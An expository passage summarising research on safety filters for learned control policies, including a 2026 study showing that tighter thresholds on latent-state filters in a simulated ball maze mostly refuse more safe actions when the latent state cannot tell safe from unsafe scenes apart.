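When the researchers removed the penalty for restrictiveness on the cart task, the filter still worked well but the policy earned less. Failures increased when they no longer ran extra simulations from states where earlier runs had failed or earned high rewards. Finding the filter's weak points in simulation therefore appears to have prevented some failures in the environment.

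The certain region grew less on the walking task, and the policy's return levelled off. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method has difficulty expanding that region when a machine has many moving parts. They also state that the filter ensures safety in the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the certain region. If the networks all make the same wrong prediction, as they did for the car in the slippery zone, the filter adds no margin.

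### When a wider margin only refuses more safe actions

A tighter threshold helps if the filter rates dangerous actions as more dangerous than safe ones. If the filter's model lacks the information to tell them apart, a tighter threshold makes the filter refuse both.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a simulated ball that has to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze. A randomly placed block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. A planner chooses actions based on a world model's latent state. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

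The researchers compared three filters. The first used the planner's own latent state. The second used the latent state of a world model that was also trained on examples of safe and unsafe actions. The third processed the images with a separate network trained only on those examples. They set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out unsafe actions to limit the chance that a new unsafe action from the same distribution passes.

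The table shows how many safe actions two of the filters refused as the researchers lowered the share of unsafe actions that could pass.

| Unsafe actions allowed to pass | Safe actions refused, planner's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

Going from 2% to 0.2% made the first filter reject another 37% of the safe actions, and the second only another 12%. The filter that used the jointly trained latent state did about as badly as the first.

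To find the reason, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. At the 2% setting, it refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of 116. A tighter threshold could prevent those 116 false permits only by also refusing the action in the 116 matching safe scenes. The filter that used the separate network was correct in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

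The paper also proves a lower limit on the share of safe actions a filter must refuse. The researchers divide the data into cells of similar latent states and actions, and consider a filter that makes one decision for each cell. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe one, the filter can refuse the unsafe action only by refusing all ten. To let no recorded unsafe action through, it must therefore refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. This share was about 96% of safe actions for the planner's latent state and 45% for the separate network. A trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer, but it can't separate two scenes that have the same latent state.

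At the 2% setting, the filter with the planner's latent state let through 1.8% of all unsafe actions, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. If a policy's best route runs close to the block, most of its unsafe proposals will be unsafe for that reason, and its rate of false permits could be far above 2%. The filter with the separate network let through 3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block.

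These differences affected how often the planner succeeded. With no filter, it reached the goal in 72% of the solvable episodes. The filter with the separate network left that rate unchanged and reduced collisions with the block from 11% of episodes to 1%, and collisions with the walls from 37% to 6%. The filter that used the planner's own latent state reduced wall collisions further, to 1%, but the planner reached the goal in only 39% of the solvable episodes. In the other 61%, that filter stopped the ball short of both the goal and any collision.
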